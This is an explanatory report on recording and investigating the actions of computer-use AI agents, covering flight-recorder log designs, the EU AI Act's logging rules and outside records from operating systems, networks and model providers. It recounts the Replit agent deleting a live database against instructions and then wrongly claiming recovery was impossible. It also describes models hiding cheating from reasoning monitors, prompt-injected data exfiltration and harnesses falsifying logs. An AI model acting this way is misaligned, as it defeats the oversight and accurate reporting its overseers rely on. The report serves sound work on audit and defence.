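The robot draft separates the decision, the demand and the measured result. If the controller asks a wheel to turn and it does not move, the demand and the result differ, so the investigator knows to look for a mechanical fault or an obstacle. Bindschaedler and colleagues make a similar separation and specify that the effects field should hold the observable outcome, not the agent's interpretation of it. For the deleted folder, the field would hold the change in the folder's contents rather than the model's message that it had archived the files.

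The robot draft requires manufacturers to record little about the robot's operation. The decision field is optional, and so are the fields for motors, sensors, cameras and commands. A record containing little more than the date, the time and a checksum would comply. Even the robot's version number is optional, although the manufacturer's name and the contact details of a responsible person are compulsory.

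The robot draft by Winfield and colleagues proposes recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten. This timing would not suit a computer-use agent. An agent that clicks every two seconds would make about five clicks between images, and a menu could open and close without appearing in either image. Because an agent acts in separate steps, its recorder can save an image with every action instead of at fixed intervals. The draft's practice of including both the recorder's time and the robot's in each record is useful, though. Investigators had to align two recordings of Flight 447 by matching alarms, and they could face a similar problem with an agent whose tools run on several machines.

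The Agent Flight Recorder also has gaps. Its list of code hashes does not include the model version, and its context field lists the sources used but not the complete input. If a web page has changed since the agent read it and no earlier entry contains the original, an investigator cannot recover that page from its hash. A recorder for computer-use agents would need to add the full input, the model version and the screenshots.

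### Whether to record the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they propose an action, for example "the user wants these files gone, so I will delete them." Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder keeps only the proposed action. They deliberately exclude the reasoning, even though it looks like the explanation an investigator wants. They argue that reasoning text varies between providers and model versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may prohibit logging it.

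Forensic researchers are more inclined to collect this written reasoning, usually called the chain of thought. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) include it in their list of the traces that AI systems leave for criminal investigators. They judge that investigators can use existing techniques to establish which actions an AI system performed, but need new ones to link those actions to a user's input, even when the chain of thought and the logs are available.

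There is good evidence that the reasoning contains useful information. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to monitor another for cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught much more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised a model's suspicious reasoning during training, the model could learn to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and keep cheating.

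Even without such training, a model's reasoning can also omit what drove its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models questions with and without a hint at an answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old by now, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. Still, an investigator can't rule out a planted instruction just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

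Often the investigator would not even have the model's full reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic generally gave developers only summaries of their newer models' reasoning. A summary may leave out the sentence that matters or introduce its own errors.

The records of an earlier accident were more directly useful. Staeves and colleagues tested their list against the NTSB's investigation of a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The published evidence included the car's speed measurements, its classifications of the object ahead and its predictions of where that object would go. The car's software used those values to decide when to brake, so they were part of the cause of the car's actions. A model's written reasoning may also have influenced its action, but the text alone doesn't establish how much.

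Some methods explain a model's output from its internal workings. Staeves and colleagues point out that nobody has evaluated these methods for forensic use, most need the original input, and their uncertainty is unknown, which makes the results hard to defend in court. It therefore seems sensible to keep the agent's reasoning where contracts and privacy allow, label it as the full text or a summary, and use it as a source of leads. It should not replace the record of the input or the action.

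### Replaying a session and running the agent again

One of the two meanings of "replay" is playing back the recorded outputs. An investigator steps through the screenshots, proposed actions and results in order, without using the model. Bindschaedler and colleagues did this with their five SWE-agent runs. Playback gives the same result every time, including any errors or omissions in the log.

The other option is to rerun the model on the original task. The second run may differ from the first even if no one falsified the log.

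Rerunning an agent may not reproduce its original actions, partly because of sampling. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one partly at random. Small differences accumulate over a long session. If each step in a 300-step session had a 99% chance of matching the original, and the steps were independent, the chance of matching all of them would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

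Developers can set the randomness setting, called temperature, to zero so that the software always picks the likeliest piece of text, but its answers may still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. Servers process requests in groups, and the size of a group can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can change the result because of rounding. For example, if a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would leave 100, but adding 0.4 and 0.4 first would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. When the team rewrote the calculations so that group size had no effect, all 1,000 answers were identical. People who run the model themselves can use this fix, but customers of a hosted model depend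 on the provider to apply it.

The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model. Kodathala tested 15 hosted models and archived the raw requests and responses so that other people could audit the runs, even though they could not repeat them on a fixed version of each model.

An agent's action can also depend on the rest of its context. In another test, Kodathala put an instruction to send data to an outsider in the middle of an otherwise harmless log. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused when the log was about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) but tried to send the data at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash tried only at 4,000, a pattern that might be chance. A rerun that omits an old email or shortens the conversation is therefore a different test.

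Outside services change too. The web page may have changed, a search may return different results, and the deleted folder may no longer exist. The investigator can avoid some of this by running the model again and supplying the recorded results of its tool calls. This is also much safer than letting the agent repeat a payment or a deletion. It works until the model proposes an action it did not take the first time, such as opening another folder, because the log has no result to supply.

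Rerunning a single step many times can still help test an explanation. For the deleted folder, an investigator could give the model the recorded input 20 times with the suspicious web page and 20 times with the page removed, executing none of the actions it proposes. If the model proposed deletion 18 times with the page and once without it, the page would be a likely cause, though the test could not prove what happened in the original run. The test also requires the exact input and the same model version, which is another reason to record both.

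### Screenshots of passwords and other people's data

A record detailed enough to explain an agent's click also captures much of what is on the user's computer. A screenshot may show a password, a bank balance or a message from a friend who doesn't know about the agent. Text logs have the same problem when the agent types a password or opens a customer list. An agent's screenshots can include anything the user has open, whereas a flight recorder's microphone is confined to the cockpit.

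The obvious precaution is to blank out sensitive areas of a screenshot before storing it. This protects people well if the software recognises everything sensitive, but the stored screenshot no longer matches what the model received. If a planted instruction was in the blanked area, the evidence is gone. Designers can reduce the problem by not collecting sensitive data, for example by giving the agent a separate browser profile and pausing the recording while the user types passwords. The log should record the pause so that an investigator doesn't mistake it for missing evidence.

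Encryption lets a recorder keep more data while fewer people see it. In the Agent Flight Recorder's private mode, each event has its own key. An auditor who receives the key for one screenshot decrypts it, hashes the contents and compares the result with the hash in the event's record. The auditor then checks that the record belongs to the anchored log. Checking only that an event's record has not changed doesn't require a key.

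This works only for whole events, so if a screenshot shows both the "Delete" button and a colleague's medical appointment, the auditor sees both. Some information, including the time and the name of the tool, also remains unencrypted. Anyone with access to the records could learn, without reading any messages, that the agent used the email tool 40 times at two in the morning.

Destroying a key can serve as erasure, because nobody can practically read the encrypted contents without it. Kodathala's gateway, which clears the encrypted contents themselves, does so once they pass a set age and logs the erasure. But the way the Agent Flight Recorder creates its keys makes it hard to erase a single event. HKDF, a standard function for deriving one key from another, produces a key for each epoch from a master secret, and then a key for each event:

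`epoch key = HKDF(master secret, epoch number)`

`event key = HKDF(epoch key, event number)`

The same inputs always give the same key, so deleting one event's key achieves nothing while the operator can calculate it again from the epoch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the operator must destroy or replace the epoch key. By the same logic, the operator could recalculate the epoch key from the master secret, so the operator must destroy the master secret too, after separately saving the keys for everything worth keeping.

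A simpler alternative is a random key for each event. At 32 bytes each, a million keys take up 32 megabytes, and the operator can delete one without affecting the rest. But the operator has to protect and back up a million keys instead of one secret, and erasure fails if an old backup still has the deleted key.

The hash that remains in the log can also reveal short or predictable contents. If an event contained only a four-digit PIN, someone could hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match. Adding a long random value to the contents before hashing prevents this, as long as the operator deletes that value too. Destroying the key does not erase copies that an auditor has already decrypted. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, depends on the jurisdiction, on how long the operator keeps data and on whether the remaining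 information can be linked to a person.

### Which agents European law covers

The EU's AI Act contains the most relevant logging rules, but they apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

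Article 12 does not specifically require screenshots, the model's input or a hash chain. Providers have to decide which events are relevant, and they could reasonably reach different conclusions.

Two other articles set how long logs must be kept. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers, the companies that place systems on the market, to keep them for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum in paragraph 6 for deployers, the organisations or professionals who use the systems. Both duties cover only logs the party controls, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. If an agent stores its log only on a customer's computer, the vendor may have nothing to retain. Six months would cover the scheduled task that does its damage three weeks later, if someone keeps the log.

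None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late, but did not rewrite the three articles. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. For some Annex I products, the Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where existing product law gives equivalent protection.

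Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change significantly. A vendor that rebuilds its agent every year will probably not stay exempt for long.

An agent is not high-risk just because it operates a computer. Annex III covers particular uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) stresses that it does not cover every AI system in those areas. An agent sold to screen job applicants would normally be covered, but one that tidies a downloads folder or books a train would not.

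General-purpose agents are harder to classify because one product can do all of these things. An employer who uses an ordinary office agent to rank applicants may take on a provider's duties, since the Act can treat someone who gives a system a high-risk purpose as its provider. The original vendor must normally help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

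These rules do not cover most home users. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so someone whose agent deletes the family photographs had no duty to keep a log. The vendor also has no duty under Articles 12 and 19 unless the agent counts as high-risk.

### Draft standards for AI logs

Two draft standards should give providers more detail. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, is aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

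The two standards are meant to work together. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act. Once the EU formally recognises a European standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft's topics include choosing events through risk management, monitoring by deployers and the instructions for use.

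In June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 was at public enquiry, an earlier stage. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, also lists the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. Providers preparing for December 2027 therefore have a fairly stable technical text but less certainty about the document that would give them legal protection.

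Two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, address record-keeping for agents. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe one that defines a hash-chained log format with optional signatures. Zhao examines the other, AIMS, which covers how agents identify themselves and obtain permission. It requires tamper-evident audit records and specifies seven minimum fields for them. Both drafts are unfinished, and neither creates a legal duty.

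The AIMS fields include the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log could meet that minimum by recording that the agent sent an email but not the recipient. For a computer-use agent, the equivalent entry would be "click", without the coordinates.

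## Records written by the agent's own software and records written outside it

Even a detailed log of clicks, inputs and approvals has only one source if the harness wrote all of it. A hash chain can reveal later changes to the log, but not whether the harness left out an action or recorded one that never happened. To detect those errors, an investigator needs a record from another source.

### The Replit agent's explanation

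In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a company that hosts software projects. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the model replied that it had panicked after a database query returned nothing, and that he could not undo the deletion. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

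Lemkin could confirm the deletion by looking at the database, and he disproved the model's claim about recovery by trying to recover the data. If he had relied on that claim, he would have given up data that he could still recover. He had no way to check whether anything like panic had caused the deletion. When a model is asked why it did something, it generates new text from the conversation so far, including any accusation in it, and this text may not describe what produced the earlier command.

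A harness's log is better evidence than an agent's later apology in chat, because ordinary code writes the log at the time of the action. But if nothing else recorded the session, an investigator has to trust the log too.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that a log of this kind cannot support a claim that an agent always followed the rules, however well its keeper seals it. The proof returns to the invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment. The firm claims that every such email its agent sent in March 2026 had a valid permission. The argument runs as follows:

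1. Suppose the agent sent two emails, *a* and *b*, both with permission. Its log lists *a* and *b*, and the firm's claim is true.
2. Suppose instead that the agent also sent a third email, *c*, without permission, and that *c* never reached the log. The log again lists *a* and *b*, but the claim is false.
3. The two logs are identical, so their hashes and signatures can be identical too. An anchor does not help, because it is a hash of the same two entries.
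4. An auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" is wrong if the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" is wrong if it did not.
5. The auditor can therefore only answer "undecidable".

Every outgoing email has to pass through the firm's mail gateway server, so the auditor can use the gateway's log to tell the two cases apart. If the log lists *c*, the email went out. The gateway does not record permissions, so the auditor also needs the log of the server that issues them. If that log is complete and contains no permission for *c*, the firm's claim is false.

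A single email of this kind, such as the one to the press address in Zhao's example, refutes the claim for the whole month, even if most of the other records are missing. Supporting the claim takes much more evidence. Matching entries in three separately written logs establish that one email on 4 March followed the policy. The permission server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged its delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and attachment. To support the claim for all of March, the auditor would have to match every delivery in the gateway's log in the same way and have good reason to believe that no email could leave by another route.

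Outside records can also differ from the agent's log without showing why. In another part of the example, the agent's signed log passes its check and lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway's log lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The verdict on that email is undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program sent it, identifies the sender.

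Zhao's proof includes no measurements and relies on a simplified model, which assumes that the people who run the agent may omit actions but never invent them, and that independent records are always accurate. Experiments on real harnesses have tested what happens without the first assumption.

### Sixteen frameworks and one writer

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Three keep an append-only audit log, and one of these also computes a checksum over its log. The other thirteen, including Codex, keep no such log, though some may still save their sessions.

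A language model carried out the audit and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard. People re-checked other parts of the audit but not this one, so the result depends on how well two models read code. The audit excluded Claude Code because its source is not public.

The researchers then tested whether a hash chain would expose a harness that recorded false information from the start. They added a chain to the record of aider, a coding harness, and modified the harness to falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a fabricated model statement that all the tests had passed. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, as it should have, because a chain detects only changes made after the harness writes an entry.

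Records can be incomplete even if no one falsifies them. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It also rejects calls with an argument it does not accept, and does not save those exchanges either. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent as released, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, and found that 37 of 412 calls (9%) were missing from the records. The missing calls came from 19 of the 28 runs.

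The harness had refused at least 35 of those 37 calls, so they probably changed nothing on the computer, but they would still matter to an investigator who wanted to know what the model had tried to do. Among 365 unaltered records, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. A tamper-evident recorder that takes its events from such a file will preserve the file's gaps. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed saved SWE-agent runs through their recorder, and their tests would not have revealed any calls missing from those files.

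### What a careful reader can detect

Dai and colleagues tested whether an experienced investigator could notice when a log is wrong. They ran five harnesses on 14 coding tasks, twice each, for 140 runs. Eight tasks recreated failures from real software incidents, and six came from a public collection of bug reports. Each run lasted at most seven minutes.

Three AI models and a panel of people then read the records, along with two files that the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code. The readers had to name the fault that the agent had worked on. In a separate test, they judged whether someone had altered a record. For this test, the researchers copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or invented one item in each copy.

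| Reader | Named the fault from the final code alone | Named the fault from the record | Flagged altered records | Flagged unaltered records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | Not tested | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records were useful for finding faults, but the readers were poor at detecting alterations. Gemini flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Sonnet's false-alarm rate was much lower but would still cause trouble in practice. If an auditor had 1,000 records, 10 of them altered, Sonnet would flag about 5 of the altered records and 51 of the others at these rates, so fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be correct. Gemini would flag 8 or 9 of the altered records and more than 400 of the others.

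The researchers kept fixing their alteration program until Sonnet, shown the original and altered copies side by side, could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. Cruder edits would probably be easier to notice.

Missing replies were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet doubted 7 of the 14 with a reply left out and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 with a reply left out and 11 of 14 faithful ones. The samples are small, but neither model showed any sign of being able to recognise an omission. Sonnet did identify all 14 records with the invented statement about the tests. But when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that statement as the agent's own report every time.

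The models also overestimated how much independent support their answers had. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on, and a fixed rule identified the source of each passage. By that rule, between 41% and 69% of the quotations came from something other than the agent's own words, but the models estimated 87% to 96%. An investigator who uses a model to read logs should therefore not rely on it to judge which parts of the log have independent support.

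### Comparing the harness's record with an outside record

Every harness has to call a model and act on a computer, so Dai and colleagues recorded both. A program between the harness and the model logged every request and reply. Another program logged each process that started on the computer, each file that changed and each process's exit code, a number that indicates whether the process succeeded. This outside record had its own hash chain, and a public service timestamped its latest entry.

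A short program then compared the outside record with the harness's record. Messages found only in the outside record were ones the harness had omitted, and messages found only in the harness's record were ones it had invented or rewritten. Accountants do much the same when they reconcile a company's books with its bank statements.

The comparison needs some exemptions because a harness legitimately writes a few things that the model never sends or receives. For example, when a run ends, the harness may save the last command's output without sending it to the model. The exemptions strongly affected the false-alarm rate.

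| Records tested | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged for an invention or rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 115 records from new runs with a second model | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
| 84 runs with a third model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| 56 later runs of two other harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

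The comparison wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records, or 32%. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, the unsent output of a final command, and further exemptions reduced the total to one. But 37 is the fairer figure because the researchers wrote some of those exemptions after reading the records, so the lower total does not show how the method would perform on records nobody had seen.

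They dealt with this problem by committing every rule before the 84 runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison then found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about inventions or rewrites. It also reported omissions in 15 of the unaltered records, but these were real, because SWE-agent had dropped the calls. With no false alarms in 84 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.6%, by the statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. It could be somewhat higher, since the runs repeat the same 14 tasks.

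The result for the two harnesses added later is slightly weaker than it looks. The scoring program chosen beforehand could not read one harness's database properly and missed five omissions. The researchers counted these after decoding the data. The comparison also reported omissions in six unaltered records from the other harness, which stores shortened versions of long files.

The comparison did much better than the readers, though not on exactly the same test. It found 98 alterations in the 115 pairs that the readers saw, but for those pairs it could also consult the unaltered copies. Giving the models the outside record to read did not help them name faults more often, and the researchers did not test whether it would help them find alterations.

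Recording both boundaries was necessary. In one experiment, the researchers made a harness report failed tests as passed, both in its record and to the model. The log of model traffic then contained the same false result as the harness's record, so comparing the two revealed nothing. The exit codes exposed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred and caused no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. The researchers also tested the comparison with a model trying to evade it, and they found and fixed a weakness.

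Logging the model traffic added only about a thousandth of a second to each call. An outside record needs about 1.08 times the storage of the harness's record, but the researchers' version used 2.78 times as much. Two harnesses rewrote their entire file at every step, and the recorder kept every version. If the same ratios held for a 60-megabyte session with screenshots, the outside record would take between 65 and 167 megabytes.

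### From coding tasks to a graphical desktop

All of this evidence comes from short coding tasks. No agent in the study operated a computer through its screen, and the results may not carry over to one that does.

The comparison matches text word for word, which works well for commands and replies. It ignores messages shorter than 20 characters, so it would skip coordinates such as "512, 742", which have only eight. Designers could lower the limit, but an agent may click the same point many times, so they would also need to match the time and order of the clicks. If the harness saves a full-size screenshot but sends the model a smaller one, the two files will not match even though both are genuine.

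The environment boundary is also harder to observe for a computer-use agent than for a coding agent. A coding agent usually acts by starting processes, and each one has an exit code. A click on "Delete" in a file manager that is already open may start no new process, so there is no exit code. A log of file changes would contain the deletion but not the click that caused it. To connect the two, a recorder would need the mouse input, an image of the screen and the file change, all timestamped by the same clock.

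### Where to keep an outside record

An outside record can come from the operating system, the host of a virtual machine, a network gateway or the company that provides the model. Each source can record only part of what the agent does, and each is under someone's control.

| Place | What a recorder there can see | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Processes, file access and network connections, and the screen if designers include it | Most effects on remote services | The computer's owner or administrator, and possibly an agent with administrator rights |
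| Virtual machine host | The virtual screen, keyboard and mouse input, disk contents and network traffic | Often which program inside the machine made a change, and most effects on remote services | The company or person who runs the host |
| Network gateway | Emails, uploads and other traffic that passes through it | Changes on the computer itself, and the contents of encrypted traffic it cannot open | Usually an employer or network operator |
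| Model provider | Everything the harness sends to the model, including screenshots, and every reply | Whether the harness carried out a proposed action, and anything it did not send | The provider, which may also sell the agent |

Zhao recommends that organisations name a second system to record each kind of consequential action and routinely compare its records with the agent's. The right system depends on the action, since a mail gateway's records are good evidence that an email was sent but don't show whether a photograph was deleted.

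### Recording from the operating system

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-documented recorder of this kind for agents. It runs on Linux and uses eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Developers do not have to change the agent to use it.

AgentSight collects two streams of data. It reads the agent's conversation with the model by attaching to the encryption software on the computer and copying messages before encryption or after decryption. It also collects events from the kernel, such as a program starting, a file opening or a network connection. It links the two streams by following every process that the agent starts, looking for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and checking whether a filename, web address or command in the reply also appears in the event. A second language model then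 reads the combined trace and looks for suspicious behaviour.

In one test, the researchers asked a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction to read a file of user account details and send it to an outside server. AgentSight captured the sequence from the web page to the transfer and condensed 521 events into 37. A second model rated the sequence as a likely attack because the agent's actions did not fit its task. A list of tool calls might have contained only the successful build command.

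Recording slowed the agent, Claude Code, by an average of 2.9% across three tasks, with a range of 0.4% to 4.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with the recorder and three times without it. They tested the system's usefulness in just three case studies and did not report how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms. The evidence shows that this kind of recording is practical, but not how reliable the second model's judgements are.

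AgentSight follows the processes that a computer-use agent starts, so it could miss a deletion the agent makes by clicking in a file manager that the user had already opened. It would probably record the agent creating a scheduled task but not what the task later did, because the operating system starts the task. The program that collects the data runs on the same computer as the agent, so an agent with full administrator rights could in principle stop it or change its files, although Zheng and colleagues describe the boundaries it monitors as tamper-proof. Sending each event promptly to another machine would protect the events recorded before the agent interfered.

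### Agent logging in Windows

Microsoft has committed in principle to having the operating system record what agents do. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) requires agents to be able to produce logs of their activities and adds that Windows "should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log". It also sets the goal of making all of an agent's actions observable and distinguishable from the user's.

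The most useful step towards that goal is to give each agent a separate account. If the agent and the user share an account, an event log may show that the account deleted a file without showing which of them did it, much like the fourth email in Zhao's example. With separate accounts, the log distinguishes them. Microsoft introduced these accounts in a preview feature that is off by default and that only an administrator can turn on. The audit log was a design principle for that preview, which doesn't show that Windows now verifies agents' logs.

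Agents on Windows can use connectors, programs that give them access to an application or tool such as File Explorer. According to Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025), an agent's calls to connectors registered with Windows pass through a proxy, which checks permissions and logs every interaction. Microsoft says in its developer documentation that both users and administrators can audit these interactions. But connectors do not have to be registered, as the security firm Origin points out, and the proxy does not cover unregistered ones. It also would not log an ordinary click on a "Delete" button, since a click is not a call to a connector.

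Workplaces have more options. In *Preparing for what's next* (2025), Microsoft promised that IT administrators would be able to observe agent accounts' actions with familiar event-log tools. When an agent runs in the user's own session, Windows can tag the processes it starts, according to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*. These tags would help an investigator separate the agent's commands from the user's, although they may not show whether the agent or the user clicked a button in an open program.

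Some of these features were still incomplete in October 2026. The announcement *Microsoft Execution Containers* covered the general release of a tool that limits which files and network destinations an agent can reach. It argued that "an agent cannot be its own security authority", which applies equally well to logs. But it described two other features as coming soon. Microsoft's identity service would help tell agent activity from user activity, and IT teams would be able to monitor local agents through a product called Agent 365.

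*Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) lists coding and desktop agents on users' devices among the agents that Microsoft's security software can monitor. Customers may need an Agent 365 add-on or a broader business licence to use these features. Most home users will have neither and are also the least likely to have another outside record.

### Recording from the host, the network or the model provider

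A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and its host is the real computer that runs it. The host supplies the virtual screen, keyboard, mouse and disk, so it could record what the agent saw and clicked without relying on any program inside the virtual machine. An agent with full control of the virtual machine normally could not change the host's files. This makes the host a promising place to record graphical computer use, but neither Dai and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues tested this.

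Microsoft rents out hosted machines of this kind, called Cloud PCs, for agents. Microsoft's *Security overview* says that the service audits the agent's actions and attributes them to the agent. When a session ends, the service destroys the credentials, returns the machine to its original state and finalises the audit logs. The log can therefore outlast the machine's contents, unlike a log whose only copy is inside a disposable container. But Microsoft runs both the machine and the monitoring, so a customer in a dispute with Microsoft would still depend on the company's records.

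A network gateway is useful when the agent's action affects someone else. It can show that an email left the firm and compute a hash of the attachment. But it misses any traffic that takes another route, such as a phone's mobile connection. Dai and colleagues prevented this by closing every network route except the one through their logging program. In the 84 runs with rules fixed beforehand, no outside connection succeeded. Such strict isolation suits an experiment better than an office assistant that has to browse the web.

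The model provider's copy is valuable because the person who runs the agent cannot edit it. For those 84 runs, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the outside record exactly. The two harnesses tested later received their replies as a continuous stream, and the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for one and 234 of 316 for the other. All the returned copies matched, but an investigator could not have relied on finding any particular call.

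The model provider's copies may not exist by the time someone needs them. The researchers retrieved theirs within 24 hours, and some business customers choose settings under which the provider keeps no data. A person who runs an open model at home has no provider to ask. When one company supplies both the agent and the model, as OpenAI does with Codex, that company controls the provider's copy. The copy could help settle a dispute between an employer and a client, since neither controls it, but it would be weaker evidence in a dispute between the user and OpenAI.

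## How to find what an agent changed

An outside record can show which commands an agent ran, but one command can change far more than its text suggests. If the agent starts an installer, the installer may copy hundreds of files, run its own scripts and alter settings, while the harness logs only one tool call and perhaps a successful exit code.

Take an invented example on a Linux laptop. The owner asks an agent to free some disk space and schedule backups. The agent makes five tool calls, all of them shell commands:

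| Time | Entry in the harness's log |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | Delete the folder "old-projects" |
| 14:05 | Download and run the installer for a backup program |
| 14:08 | Create an access token at a cloud storage service and save it in a file |
| 14:09 | Create a scheduled task that runs the backup at 02:00 every night |
| 14:11 | Email a report to the owner's team |

The installer adds a package of 214 files and a line in the owner's shell profile, a file of commands that runs whenever someone opens a new terminal. Many real installers add such a line so that the computer can find the new program. The log has five entries, and none of them lists the profile, the 214 new files or the 3,100 files in the deleted folder.

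The owner asked for the deletion and the scheduled task, even if the agent chose the wrong folder. The package, the changed profile, the token and the email are side effects.

### Comparing the disk before and after

State comparison can find the changed profile without the agent's log. *A General Strategy for Differential Forensic Analysis* (Simson Garfinkel, Alex Nelson and Joel Young, 2012) describes the general method. An investigator makes two complete copies of a system's disk, called images, at different times, then extracts the same features from each and lists the differences. For files, useful features include the path (the file's name and location), the timestamps and a hash of the contents.

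| Before and after | Likely change |
|---|---|
| The path exists only in the second image | Someone or something created the file |
| The path exists only in the first image | Deletion |
| One path has gone, and the same file appears under another | Renaming |
| The path is the same but the hash differs | New contents |
| The path and hash are the same but a timestamp differs | A program touched the file without changing its contents |

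The method needs an image from before the agent started, and most owners won't have one. A recent backup may work instead. Some file systems can also take a snapshot, which preserves the earlier state without copying the whole disk. When a program changes a file, the system writes the new data elsewhere and leaves the old data in place. As a result, if "old-projects" in the example takes up 12 gigabytes, deleting it frees almost no space until someone deletes the snapshot too.

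A list of hashes is much smaller. At 150 bytes per file, a list covering 500,000 files takes 75 megabytes. It would show that the shell profile had changed but not which line was new, and it could not restore the deleted folder.

A computer also changes its own files constantly. Browsers update their caches, programs write logs and the operating system installs updates, so an investigator has to filter out changes unrelated to the agent. A filter that excludes the whole browser folder would also hide an extension the agent had installed there.

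Even a perfect comparison shows only the net change between two moments. If the agent copied a customer list to a temporary folder, uploaded it and deleted the copy between the two images, the comparison might show no trace of this. It also can't separate the agent's changes from the owner's if both were working during that period.

### Successive disk images of OpenClaw

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) applied state comparison to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It can run commands, control a browser, send email and manage a calendar.

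The researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. Then they set up a virtual machine running Debian Linux and saved an image of its disk before installing the agent. They carried out one action at a time, such as installing OpenClaw, sending it a message or adding a calendar event, and saved another image after each. A program compared each image with the one before it to find the five kinds of change above. After filtering out background activity, they opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed.

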